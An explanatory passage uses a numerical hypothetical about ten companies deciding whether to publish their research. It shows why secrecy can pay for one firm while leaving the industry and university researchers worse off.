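A hypothetical example shows why the number of companies matters too. Suppose ten companies each run 100 research projects a year, and each project produces one result its owner can use. If all ten publish, each can also use one in 20 of the other nine companies' results, for a total of 100 + 45 = 145. Now suppose secrecy makes research more profitable, so each company runs 120 projects but learns nothing from the others. The industry does 20% more research, but each company has only 120 useful results. With two companies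 instead of ten, each would have more useful results under secrecy, because publishing would give each only 105.

Even among the ten, a company does best if it alone keeps its results secret. It runs 120 projects and still learns from the other nine, for a total of 165. Each company therefore has a reason to stop publishing, although all ten would be worse off if they all did. University researchers would also lose, since they would no longer see the companies' results and would gain nothing from the extra profits.
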